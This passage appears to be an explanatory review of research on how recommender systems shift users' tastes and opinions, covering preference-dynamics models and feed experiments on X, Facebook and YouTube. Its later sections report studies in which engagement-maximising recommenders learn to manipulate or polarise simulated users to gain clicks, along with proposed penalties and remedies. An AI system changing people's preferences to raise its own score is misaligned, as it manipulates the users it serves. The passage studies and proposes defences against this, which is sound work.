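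They then ran a three-week experiment on Facebook videos, with 37,000 users in each group. It covered people for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week were likely to contain borderline nudity. For the treated group, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. These users saw fewer of those videos, and the reduction grew over time. Their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

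This is good evidence that the demotion improved engagement, but weak evidence that preferences had been drifting. Summarizing their work in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) mention two problems: a recommender may amplify clicks that never reflected what a user wanted, or it may follow her after her wants have changed. The demotion could have helped in either case, and the experiment did not measure what users liked before or after.

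Penalising harm in the ranking formula can also fail. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that never recommends harmful content, although users can find it elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the platform minimises harm by maximising clicks, because a user who is clicking isn't looking elsewhere. Adding a harm penalty of any size then leaves the best ranking unchanged.

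Adding borderline videos to recommendations can reduce users' exposure to harmful material if their tastes stay fixed, but increase it if the videos change those tastes. Suppose users click on a recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise look elsewhere, where 5% of what they choose is harmful. The overall rate of harm is 1%. The platform then adds borderline videos, which raise the click rate to 90%. With fixed tastes, harm would fall to 0.5%. But if the videos also give users a taste for harmful material, so that it makes up 15% of what they choose elsewhere, harm rises to 1.5%. In a simulation based on film ratings, Chee and colleagues found that rankings designed to account for changing tastes did up to 77% better than the alternatives at balancing clicks against harm.

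### Models built from psychological effects

Curmei and colleagues think modellers should start from known psychological effects, and they write equations for three of them. In their mere exposure model, a user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever she sees, even if she dislikes it. At a rate of 0.2, the user at (−0.8, 0.6), who hates cookery, would move to (−0.44, 0.48) after a cookery video. She would dislike cookery less, whereas under biased assimilation she disliked it more. The odour experiment fits neither rule, because repeated exposure left ratings of unpleasant smells unchanged.

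In Curmei and colleagues' operant conditioning model, a user moves towards an item that was better than she had come to expect, and away from one that was worse. If the recommender keeps choosing what she seems to like best, her interest grows until her expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then starts a decline, which continues until she has lost interest and something else catches her attention. Curmei and colleagues report finding no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature, which may be a weakness of the model.

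The third effect is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's satisfaction to return to its usual level. In the model, a user's taste drifts back towards a fixed baseline, whatever she sees. Combining this with mere exposure gives a compromise. If the recommender shows one item forever, her taste settles at

(g · item + h · baseline) / (g + h)

where g is the rate of mere exposure and h the rate of return. With the rates used in the simulations, 0.1 and 0.01, she ends up ten-elevenths of the way to the item. If the rates were equal, she would stop halfway. In all these models taste stays within limits, unlike in the model of Jiang and colleagues, where interest can grow forever.

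### What boredom does in the long run

Returning to a baseline is different from getting bored, because someone who is tired of a song today may love it again next month. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe boredom with each item by a satiation level b, which starts at zero. Leaving out random variation, at each step it becomes

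b(t+1) = k(b(t) + 1) if the user has just seen the item, and k · b(t) if she has not

where k is the share of satiation that remains. Her enjoyment is her underlying liking minus λb, where λ is the strength of boredom. If all items are equally good and equally tiring, the best policy is to show them in rotation.

Leqi and colleagues assume that a user's underlying liking stays fixed. To see what happens when it can change, we can add their boredom term to the example of biased assimilation, with η = 0.2 and k = 0.5. The user starts at (0.8, 0.6), and at each step the recommender shows a cookery or a travel video, whichever she would enjoy more at that moment.

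| Step | Weak boredom (λ = 0.5): video shown | Taste afterwards | Strong boredom (λ = 1): video shown | Taste afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cookery | (0.848, 0.530) | Cookery | (0.848, 0.530) |
| 2 | Cookery | (0.887, 0.462) | Travel | (0.800, 0.600) |
| 3 | Cookery | (0.917, 0.398) | Cookery | (0.848, 0.530) |
| 4 | Cookery | (0.940, 0.340) | Travel | (0.800, 0.600) |
| 10 | Cookery | (0.993, 0.120) | Travel | (0.800, 0.600) |

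With weak boredom, the user ends up caring almost only about cookery, just as she would with no boredom. She enjoys each cookery video less, but still more than she would enjoy a travel video. With strong boredom, the recommender alternates between cookery and travel forever, and each travel video undoes the effect of the previous cookery video. A moderate difference in how easily people get bored can therefore determine whether a feed narrows their tastes.

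People can also get bored with the whole app. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a simple example in which attention halves at each step, good videos replenish it, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. In the long run, halving the quality of the videos cuts watch time to a quarter.

### What nobody has measured well

The rates in these models are mostly guesses. For example, the simulator in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) moves every user's preferences one-fifth of the way towards each item she responds to, and makes her bored with a category once it accounts for five of her last ten clicks. These numbers are reasonable for testing software, but they aren't evidence of how real people behave.

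The evidence for biased assimilation on feeds is also thin. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) extend the rule to creators and call biased assimilation well documented. However, the paper they cite for this, by Dean and Morgenstern, assumes the rule without testing it.

Several models also assume a trade-off between tastes. For example, if the vector representing a user's tastes must have length 1, she can't come to like cookery more without liking travel less. Sguerra and colleagues object that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, so their own model changes only a listener's relation to the song she has just played. A model with this trade-off will produce some narrowing whatever the recommender does, so not all of the narrowing it produces can be attributed to the recommender.

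It is also unclear what counts as exposure. Curmei and colleagues treat scrolling past a video and watching it as the same event. The boredom example assumes that a video strengthens a user's taste for its subject just as much when she is tired of that subject. If that is wrong, weak boredom might protect her after all.

Platforms have plenty of data on clicks but much less on what people like. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) accepts that personalised recommendations change what people do online, but finds it less clear that the recommendations change people's preferences.

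## Evidence that recommendations change tastes and opinions

Suppose a user who was shown 20 documentaries a week and clicked on two now clicks on four. This could have three explanations. The recommender may be showing her 40 documentaries, and she still clicks on one in ten. It may be showing her 20 that suit her better, because it now estimates her preferences more accurately. Or it may be showing her 20 of the same kind as before, and she has come to like documentaries more.

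Click logs alone can't separate these explanations. Randomly changing what people see rules out causes outside the platform, such as new friends, but it may still not show whether people choose differently because their tastes changed or only because they were offered different things. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix replaced some of the titles each group saw with titles from a chosen category, such as scripted shows. This design measures well how the titles on offer affect what people watch, but people who watch more scripted shows while Netflix is promoting them don't necessarily like scripted shows more than before.

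To detect a change in taste, Netflix would have to show all the groups an identical menu afterwards and compare their choices. Ending the promotion would not be enough, because the recommender would have learned from the extra viewing. Luo and colleagues explain the lasting effect of the sleep reminders in the same way. Researchers can instead randomise what people see and then ask them what they like or think. Most of the good experiments do this, and nearly all of them ask about politics.

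### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to stick to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological feed, assigned at random. X was not involved. The average participant spent about seven weeks in the study, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

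Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from that of switching it off. The table gives some of the raw results.

| Outcome after about seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
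| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. When the results are split by party, Republicans and independents appear to account for the change, and Democrats' views appear to have hardly moved.

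Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction and was not statistically significant. This group was three times as large as the group that had the algorithm switched on, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two estimates should add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of 0.05 by a rough calculation from the published figures, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be chance.

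Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the opposing party, although their views on particular issues moved a little. On a combined measure of party identification and affective polarization, the estimated effects of both switches were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

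Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33% and 32% respectively. The feeds differed much more in who had written the posts. News organisations wrote 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5%.

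Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from the accounts people follow. For example, the algorithm might show a user a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she might follow him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will stop seeing posts from accounts she doesn't follow but will still see his.

The data on follows fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also compared what participants would see in a chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%, for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

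The researchers randomised the feeds but not the follows, so they can't establish that following these accounts changed anyone's mind. Some people may have followed a conservative activist because their views had already moved. The mechanism also seems incomplete. Switching the algorithm off removes posts by activists the user doesn't follow, so it should undo part of the effect unless almost all of the effect comes from the followed accounts. Alternatively, people may keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that led to it. One could test this by switching the algorithm on for some users, switching it off again, and then hiding the newly followed accounts from a random half of those users.

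The asymmetry may also reflect existing differences between the two groups of users. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, since X's default is the algorithmic one. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that the groups may differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

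In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up with views close to those of people who had used it all along. This is consistent with the algorithm having a lasting effect that mostly appears within weeks. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because the two groups might have had different views even if neither had ever used an algorithmic feed.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

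Before the X study, the largest feed experiments had found no effect on political attitudes. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. One of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved a random group of users to a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

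*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that switching Facebook users to a chronological feed increased the political content they saw by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and reduced uncivil posts by 43%. Participants who kept the ordinary feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. But their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

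*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber theory more directly, in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the treated users' political leaning. These sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Much of the content that replaced the like-minded posts was politically neutral, and treated users engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained.

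A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. The share of political news in their feeds fell by more than half and people knew less about the news, but their polarization did not change significantly.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one they are often cited for, that feed algorithms don't affect opinions. All three experiments took something out of an algorithmic feed that people had already used, often for years. On X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect either. The three experiments also focused heavily on polarization, which did not change on X in either direction. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the effect on X, but they could have missed a slightly smaller one.

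Critics have also questioned the comparison between the chronological feed and the algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The control group therefore had an unusually restrictive version of the algorithm for part of the experiment. The criticism is strongest for the finding that the algorithm reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. It could also apply to the findings on attitudes if the ordinary algorithm would have influenced people more than the emergency one.

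Users also affect one another, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists this among the possible reasons for the null result on attitudes. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts from friends whose own feeds are algorithmic, and the algorithm may have influenced what those friends post. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't remove any such indirect influence. The project's leaders said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same.

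### Bots and volunteers on YouTube

Research on YouTube has concentrated on whether the recommender leads people towards extreme videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from the viewing history of each of 125 real people. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

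On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real person had, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. In a second test, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

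This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pulled every viewer steadily towards extremes, at least after it changed its algorithm in 2019. However, bots have no tastes to change, so the method can't detect whether recommendations change people's preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, but those people had been using YouTube before the study, so earlier recommendations may have helped to form those preferences. Some of the videos in their histories were probably recommended too.

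Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a site they built to look like YouTube. In the first three, each person watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. Balanced lists had two videos from each side of the issue. In slanted lists, three of the four videos took the same side as the one the person had just watched. The researchers surveyed participants' opinions roughly a week before the session and again straight after it.

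The slant affected what people watched but had almost no effect on their policy opinions. Nearly all the estimated effects on opinions were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both in the same study, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that did not.

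The studies were large enough to detect small effects, but the slanted lists changed what people watched only modestly. They raised the share of videos on a participant's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to half of one video per person over four choices. Among moderates, the randomly assigned opening video did move opinions slightly. Its estimated effects were up to two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the studies could reliably detect. If half a video has about half the effect of a whole one, the effect of the slanted lists would be close to the smallest the studies could reliably detect.

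The experiments are convincing evidence that a slanted list of recommendations doesn't radicalise most people in one sitting, but much weaker evidence about someone who watches such recommendations every evening. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group. They also cite an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

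### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied only how much people saw of the kind of post they expected to polarize them.

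In an experiment that 1,256 people completed during the 2024 election season, a browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

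Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The confidence intervals are wide, running from almost nothing to more than four degrees, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the final survey. The changes in warmth might fade too, but more slowly.

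The size of the change in exposure seems to have mattered little. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts a day in one experiment and added only 11 in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. Perhaps the first few hostile posts have most of the effect, or the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference.

### Predicted ratings as anchors

Some laboratory experiments come closer to measuring taste. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people a predicted rating for a television programme, had them watch it, and asked them to rate it immediately afterwards. The researchers had set some predictions artificially high or low, and people's ratings moved towards them. In a further experiment with jokes, ratings shifted roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had moved the prediction. Psychologists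 call this pull towards a given number anchoring.

The experiments don't establish that anyone enjoyed the programmes or jokes more. A person who can't decide between three stars and four may take the predicted rating as a hint. The experiments therefore show that recommendations can bias the ratings people report, but not that they change what people will want later.

Biased ratings still affect a recommender that learns from them. If a user would otherwise give a joke three stars, but the system shows her a prediction of four and anchoring moves her rating a fifth of the way towards it, she gives the joke 3.2. If the system then predicts 3.2 for a similar joke, she gives that one 3.04. Anchoring of this strength slows the correction of errors but doesn't make them grow. TikTok and similar platforms don't usually show predicted ratings, though a large number of likes might have a similar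 effect.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Length of change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | About 7 weeks | Issue opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
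| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | More slanted recommendations | About 23 minutes | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

Duration can't be the main reason the results differ, because an effect appeared after a week on X but not after three months on Facebook. It may still explain why Liu and colleagues found so little in a single session.

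The starting state looks more important. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years may already have experienced most of its effect, and she will keep the accounts and opinions she picked up there. Removing the algorithm is then a poor test of how it changed her. This is consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that demoting hostile posts changed people who were used to the algorithm, if followed accounts sustain the effect. Their extension demoted hostile posts from every account, including the ones a user followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves followed accounts in place.

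Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether support the same conclusion, but only loosely. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from 2020, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the estimate missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The support is loose because leaving Facebook removes followed accounts too, but also frees up time and changes where people get their news.

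Results also depend on which attitude is measured. People have often held their party loyalty for decades, while in 2023 many probably had only a vague opinion about the investigations into Trump, so it is not surprising that seven weeks could change that opinion but not party loyalty. Feelings towards the other party seem to fall in between, since switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not change them but a change aimed at the most hostile posts did.

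Differences between platforms probably contribute too. Political content made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020 and about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X, though that study excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics. X's algorithm also favoured one political side in 2023. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally could persuade just as many people while leaving the average opinion unchanged.

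Differences in the feed participants started with and in the outcomes measured seem to explain most of the disagreement, but no study has varied the two separately. The most useful experiment would switch an algorithm on for people who have never had one, on a platform other than X, and measure their views on specific issues as well as their party loyalty. New users would be the obvious participants, but only the platform itself could easily give some of them a chronological feed for their first few months.

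### Other tastes and longer periods

There is very little direct evidence of this kind about tastes in music, food, humour or anything else outside politics. Netflix's experiment measured choices, and the studies of anchoring measured ratings given within minutes. Studies of how varied people's listening and reading become, like click logs, record what people consumed, not what they would have chosen from an identical set of options. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* describes the link between what providers choose to show and what people discover they like as "poorly understood".

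The political results don't necessarily apply to other tastes. Someone who has never heard Brazilian jazz has no existing opinion of it to defend, so a recommender might change her taste in music more easily than her politics. On the other hand, political content might change minds more easily, because activists are trying to persuade their audience and most musicians aren't trying to talk anyone out of liking a rival genre.

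A music service could test at modest cost whether recommendations change listeners' tastes. It could randomly recommend more jazz to some new users and more folk to others for six months, then play everyone the same short clips of unfamiliar songs and ask how much they liked them. Repeating the test a year after both groups had returned to the same kind of feed would show whether any difference lasted.

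The other large gap in the evidence is the effect of long-term use. The longest of these feed experiments lasted three months, but many people have used algorithmic feeds for more than a decade. The short-term estimates can't simply be extrapolated. If the effect on X continued at the same rate, 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks would become about 0.9 in a year, enough to make a typical moderate more conservative than four-fifths of the population. Long-term users in the same study weren't nearly that conservative, so the effect presumably levels off. Researchers don't know where it levels off for other opinions, or whether it would be larger for someone who joined at 13.

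## When a recommender scores better by changing its users

A feed can change someone's tastes as a side effect of showing her what she already clicks on. The change can also make her engage more, so software that maximises engagement over time may learn to change people's tastes, even though nobody at the company intended it.

Suppose a platform can show a user one of two series for five rounds. She clicks on series A half the time. She clicks on series B 40% of the time in the first round, but watching it changes her taste, and from then on she clicks on it 70% of the time.

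| Series | Expected clicks, round 1 | Expected clicks, each of rounds 2–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

A recommender that maximises the next click chooses A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Reinforcement learning trains software, by trial and error, to choose the actions with the highest total reward over time, so it favours B when the reward is clicks. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each round of delay. If the series ran forever, B would still have the higher total whenever γ was above one third.

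The engineers asked only for clicks, and changing the user's taste happens to be a good way to get them. The number of clicks is the same whether B is a chess course she is glad she found or a run of conspiracy videos.

An incentive like this doesn't show that any recommender acts on it. To do so, the system must be able to learn which recommendations change people, and its recommendations must reflect what it has learned.

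### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. On a feed, this can happen because users' interests change or because the users who are hardest to predict leave. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "present" if the shift would improve the algorithm's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the training method would lead the algorithm to learn the behaviour, given enough data and capacity, and "hidden" if not. Next-click training would normally keep the advantage of series B hidden.

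A small change to training can reveal an incentive to raise future rewards. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behavior. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that had been cooperating survived the replacements because their earlier cooperation raised their scores.

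Platforms do something similar when they test several versions of a next-click recommender and keep the one with the best retention after a month. If one version happens to shift users' tastes in a profitable direction, the company may adopt it without knowing why it did better. This selection is much weaker than in the experiment because a company compares only a few versions at a time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Copying the best performers during training made its predictions improve faster, but users' interests moved faster and further. At equal accuracy, the extra movement appeared only when accuracy was above about 60%. The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever they saw, so the simulation shows that a training method can increase drift but isn't evidence that real readers' interests drift.

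The proposed remedy was to rotate the copies among separate groups of users, so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Learning to polarise simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences to increase later engagement. A recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This definition does not depend on what the software intends.

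In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Every right-wing post she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Suppose ten right-wing posts were enough to reach that maximum. On average, the recommender would get one click from those ten posts and 15 from the remaining 20, all left-wing, for a total of 16. If it showed her only left-wing posts from the start, it would get about 12.

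Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The resulting recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify a user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts to left-wing users and left-wing posts to right-wing users. In the second half, it mostly showed both groups posts from their own side. It did not use this sequence on centrists, whose clicks it could not increase by polarising them.

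This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can find an easy tampering strategy if one exists, but not that one exists on real platforms. The researchers built in the polarising effect, citing studies in which people who saw opposing views became more polarised. Nyhan and colleagues detected no such effect in their Facebook experiment, although much of the content that replaced like-minded posts was politically neutral.

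A crude alternative earned similar numbers of clicks by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training consistently led to tampering when another policy did about as well. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised users, as a side effect of choosing posts at random.

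### Estimating shifts and penalising them

A platform could try to predict such effects before it releases a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this with records of what users saw and what they chose. The records don't contain users' tastes, so the researchers assume a rule linking taste to choice. If a user's taste is the list of numbers u, the probability that she picks item x from those on offer is proportional to

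e^(β u · x)

where a larger β means that she chooses the best match more consistently. A neural network reads her history and estimates u, and training adjusts the network until its estimates predict her next choices well. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers let it propose items, simulate a choice, add that choice to the history and estimate her taste again. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how her taste would move.

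The next problem is deciding which movements are bad. Carroll and colleagues instead list a few "safe shifts" that they consider fairly harmless, and penalise departures from them. One is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how tastes would move if recommendations were random. The size of a departure is the expected value of

Σ (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

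where x_t is the item she chooses at time t, u_t is her taste under the new recommender and u_t^safe is what her taste would have been under a safe shift. Suppose the feed moves a user from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0), where the first number stands for cookery and the second for travel. She now picks a pure cookery video, which is worth 1 to her, but it would have been worth only 0.8 to her earlier self. That choice adds 0.2 to the penalty if the safe shift is no change.

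The method was tested on simulated users who became more predictable if their tastes moved towards certain points, so a recommender could score better by pushing them there. The table shows the total engagement value of the items users chose, calculated using three different sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
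| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next-click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning scored best when judged by the tastes it had induced and worst when judged by the tastes users would otherwise have had. The penalty reversed this. Some of the improvement was guaranteed, because the penalty uses the same measures as the last two columns. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with unpenalised reinforcement learning, a loss few companies would accept. It was 7.5% lower than with the ordinary next-click recommender.

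These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the neural network's estimates instead, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the network overestimated the unpenalised one's scores. For a recommender trained without a penalty, using choices simulated by the network, the network estimated that the three scores added up to 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. A platform could use such a model to compare two recommenders, but a good score wouldn't prove that a recommender is safe. Real users are also likely to change in more complicated ways than simulated ones.

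### Changes that users want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that these methods ignore whether people welcome a change. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a cookery feed led him to like them, the penalty would count this as a departure from his initial preferences, and probably from his natural shift as well. The method would also count someone's growing interest in gambling videos as safe if random recommendations would have caused it, even if that person is trying to give up gambling.

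To respect a user's meta-preferences, a platform would need to know more than whether she approves of her current tastes. Ashton and Franklin point out that people also have preferences about their future tastes and about how their tastes change. For example, someone may be happy to change her mind about cycling because of a good argument, but not because she has seen the same slogan fifty times. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a platform could show users the preferences it has inferred, and ask for consent before making a recommendation that would change what they like, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

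The objection is right, but the remedy is hard to apply. To ask for consent, the platform must first predict how a video will change someone, and nobody will answer such requests for several hundred videos a day. A more practical version would occasionally ask users which interests they would like to develop or lose, and waive the penalty for changes in those directions.

Ashton and Franklin also accept that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then follow the new ones. They think meta-preferences are generally more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how difficult it would be for a recommender to change them.

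### Leaving preference changes out of the score

Another approach is to stop rewarding the recommender for changing preferences. A recommendation can increase clicks directly, by suiting the user's current preferences, or indirectly, by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training only on the direct effect. For each possible recommendation, the software calculates future clicks as if the user's preferences had followed some default course, such as staying the same or changing as they would under random recommendations.

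If the default is no change, series B gets 0.4 clicks in every round, or 2.0 in total, which is less than A's 2.5. The recommender no longer gains from the change in taste, so it chooses A.

Unlike a penalty, this approach also gives the recommender no reason to keep users' tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues describe a program whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. The program doesn't push the person into the river, but it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. Similarly, the recommender can respond if a user becomes interested in politics because of a friend.

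A recommender with no incentive to change its users' preferences can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, and it slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Under biased assimilation, showing each user her favourite subject would narrow her tastes even if the recommender had no incentive to narrow them. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but they accept that stability is hard to prove.

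The direct effect is also difficult to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't separate it from the indirect effect, so engineers would have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. Ashton and Franklin's objection also applies. A recommender trained this way might give the mushroom-hater a taste for mushrooms by accident, but its training wouldn't reward it for helping him acquire one.

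### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Avoiding long-term training would not always work, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos at first but would come to love them. The first video is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy videos scores 0 in total after two steps and +100 after three. A recommender that looks only one step ahead would therefore leave him alone.

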